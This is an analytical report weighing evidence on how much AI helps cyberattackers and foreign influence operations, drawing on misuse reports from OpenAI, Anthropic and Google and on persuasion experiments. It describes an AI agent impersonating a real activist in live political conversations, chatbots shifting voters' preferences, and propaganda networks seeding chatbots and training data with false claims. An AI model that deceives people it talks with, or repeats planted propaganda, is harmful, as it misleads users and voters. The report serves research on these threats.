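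Counts of software flaws are even harder to interpret, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws. A sharp rise in reported flaws could therefore mean that software is becoming safer, that attackers have more flaws to exploit until everyone installs the fixes, or both.

Ransomware counts can't show by themselves how much AI helped attackers, because they also depend on police action, how many victims pay and how many admit they were attacked. Suppose the number of victims rose by 30% in a year when attackers began using AI. If it would have risen by 30% anyway, AI contributed nothing. But if police raids would otherwise have cut the number by 10%, AI and any other new factors made it 44% higher than it would have been.

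The organisers of a hacking contest can see far more than crime statisticians, but they also struggle to isolate AI's effect. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes novices solving challenges faster than in earlier years and making progress in categories where few had succeeded. The organisers consider AI the most plausible main cause. They are probably right, especially since the 2026 logs show some participants using agents, but they had no comparison group of similar novices without AI.

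Governments have drawn firmer conclusions. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", according to Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The agencies may base such warnings on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and they issued this one to persuade organisations to prepare.

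Official forecasts can also be too cautious. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The attacks that Google described in November 2026 came close to being such attacks, although Google claimed they were fully automated only up to the point of unauthorised access.

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would launch mass attacks before sites were fixed, but mass attacks did not immediately follow. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those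 that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain that month and takes it as a sign that the system was working.

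Five days without reports of mass attacks is weak evidence that AI gives attackers little help, because the defenders had an unusually prominent warning and some break-ins take weeks to discover. In the PaperCut case, by contrast, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became public. The two cases differ in the software, the flaws and the speed of the defenders' response, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of AI.

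## Evidence on influence operations

An influence operation has no moment of success as clear as the break-in in a cyberattack. Operators have to produce content, distribute it, get real people to see it and change what some of those people think or do. AI companies can observe production on their own services, so most of the good evidence that AI helps these operations concerns that step.

A gain at one step of an influence operation may not carry over to the next. If AI lets an operation post 1,000 articles a month instead of 100, but to the same 1,000 followers, its output rises tenfold and its audience does not grow. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not help them get their work in front of people.

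An operation can also reach many people without persuading them. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, and they reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about how much difference that made. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. The AI companies' cases do not meet that standard, because the companies measure at most how far the content spread.

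### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic describe that spread using the six categories in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The right-hand column shows how the two companies rated their 2026 cases.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese campaign against US tariffs; pro-government posts in Kenya |
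| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | French advertising firm's news sites; Malaysian election platform; Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Russian-run "Burke Institute"; Iranian state propaganda offices; Bangladeshi fake news; Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |
| Four | Beyond social media, for instance into news outlets | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic; Iranian fake journalists |
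| Five | Amplification by politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these cases |

The scale rates the whole operation, including what people did without AI. An operation run through a popular television channel would get a high rating even if it used a chatbot only to correct spelling.

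### What the companies found

Until October 2026, the companies mostly reported that AI gave influence operations modest help and that the operations reached small audiences. Meta reported in August 2024 that AI had given covert campaigns only incremental gains in productivity and content. Google similarly wrote in May 2026 that none of the attempts it had seen had created breakthrough capabilities.

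In June, OpenAI described two Chinese campaigns, one about data centres and electricity bills and the other about American tariffs. Most of the posts in both campaigns got little or no response.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. Few people saw the typical post, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It also found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. Copying already takes almost no effort, so AI could not have saved these operators much work on their articles.

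*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI had tracked rated above Category Two. In October, the company rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category Five and an Iranian operation Category Four. Some of the influence operations that the companies catch therefore now reach more than a tiny audience.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the events behind the Russian rating. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested that Poland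 bar entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The operation did influence a politician, but this is weak evidence of uplift from AI. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some of those reports they took credit for events they had not caused. They could probably have impersonated a Peruvian official without ChatGPT. AI did help with fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operation also ran a fake research centre, but the centre's unwitting employees in Latin America appear to have written much of its output.

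AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranians. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published almost 100 of these articles. The follower count overstates readership, and Johnson reported that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. That is plausible, although at least one fake journalist posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without an editor's approval. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client. Such a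 firm might have been able to hire a good English-language editor, in which case AI saved it money and time.

OpenAI itself wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### Volume without an audience

Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report show that the amount of content is a poor guide to reach. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X helped promote them. Anthropic rated the network Category Two because most of the articles it identified got little visible engagement from real people.

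In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which Telegram channels and local news outlets also spread. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. But according to the research group All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner mercenary company had created the station in 2017, years before Claude existed. The operator would have had the station without AI, so the uplift was in preparing the broadcasts and managing the staff.

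The Iranian operation is further evidence of this. The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranians placed, but the Iranians got the higher rating because other people's outlets carried their work. More generally, OpenAI found that operatives who placed stories in established media reached more people than those who relied on fake accounts.

Anthropic wrote that most of the content in its nine cases "drew little or no authentic engagement", and that the widest reach came through state media. In one case, staff and contractors for Russian state outlets used Claude as a sub-editor. A matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and other material aired. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

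The same report contains better evidence of labour savings. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Iranian officials had it draft campaign plans and manuals that Anthropic thought would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. In October 2025, OpenAI was still describing operators who added AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it. In some of Anthropic's later cases, however, the operators had designed the whole production process around a model.

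### One propaganda site before and after AI

The strongest field evidence of uplift comes from DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other right-leaning outlets. They then began using AI to rewrite articles, which let them draw on more sources and adjust the slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared what the site published before and after the change.

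ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a study of nearly 23,000 articles, which found that a Russian propaganda site had doubled its output of disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators therefore seem to have gained volume and breadth, but not persuasiveness.

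Unlike most misuse reports, the study includes a record of what the same operators did before they used AI, so it is much better evidence of uplift than an investigator's guess about what they could have done without AI.

The estimate could still be wrong if something else changed at about the same time. War between Israel and Hamas broke out less than three weeks after the switch, which could have given the site more to write about. The operators may also have gained money or staff. A comparison with similar sites that did not adopt AI would help separate these explanations. The survey gave participants the articles to read, so it does not show whether the site attracted more readers.

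Other researchers have found the same pattern in content production across several campaigns. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), by two researchers at the analysis firm Graphika, found that operators were producing content faster and in larger amounts. According to the paper, experts had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated.

### Experiments on persuasion

AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a 2024 paper, reports a survey of more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of those who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who had read a real propaganda article and 44% of those who had read one written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Using AI would have raised agreement among readers by about 20 percentage points for a propagandist with no writers, while one who already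 had writers would have gained cheaper text but no extra persuasion, at least with a model that old.

Recent trials have focused on conversations with chatbots. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a chatbot changed people's views roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message written by AI.

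In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed research in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates. In one trial by Rand and colleagues, published in 2025, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

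Covert posts would probably shift opinion much less than the chatbots in these trials did. The researchers paid participants to have a conversation, and the chatbot could answer each person's objections. People on social media can scroll past a post in a second, and they also see opposing messages. If a post moved its readers by 4 points but only one in 100 people who saw it stopped to read it, the average shift among everyone who saw it would be 0.04 points. The trials also do not show how much better a chatbot is than a trained human campaigner.

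One of Anthropic's cases was closer to the conversation trials. Operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent impersonate a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, and nobody has reported whether it changed anyone's mind.

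### How much small audiences prove

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether the campaigns affect public opinion. Small audiences are a good reason for doubt, but they could also make AI's help look smaller than it is.

Companies may stop an operation before it finds readers. Anthropic gives this explanation for the French network, but the timing only partly supports it. The agency registered its sites in mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had apparently run for several months without attracting many readers.

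Engagement is also hard to measure, and estimates can be too high or too low. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics controlled about 1,000 fake accounts, and its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those numbers, and the platform existed partly to create artificial views. Other operations never appear in the companies' records. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian network that had grown to more than 300 websites, was using open-source language models.

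Some operations need only a few readers. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and to compile files on UN investigators who had criticised the country. A few diplomats would be enough of an audience for that material. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that try to go viral but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure.

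Lower production costs also let operators make more attempts. Suppose each fake story has a 1% chance of getting into a major news outlet. Ten stories would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 would have about a 63% chance. The gain would be smaller if journalists learned to recognise the source, but AI would still have helped even if most of the stories failed.

One pro-Russian campaign seems to have worked on this principle. According to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the campaign sent more than 240 recipients up to 170,000 emails with links to its AI-generated content. The operatives wanted real news outlets to publish the material, even with the word "FAKE" across it.

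Influence operations may also target chatbots. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, has few human visitors. The analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the network's English-language sites had about 955 a month. Yet Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit does not show how often ordinary users ask about those claims.

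Propaganda can also get into models' training data. In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers gave a Meta model the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed Ukrainian biological laboratories, and the model completed it almost word for word. This is good evidence that the model had trained on the article, but much weaker evidence that chatbot users encounter the article's claims, because few people would type in its opening.

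*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers found a network of fake local news sites, covering 14 American states, that seemed to be aimed at AI chatbots. If chatbots repeated the sites' claims to voters, counts of visitors and shares would miss those voters.
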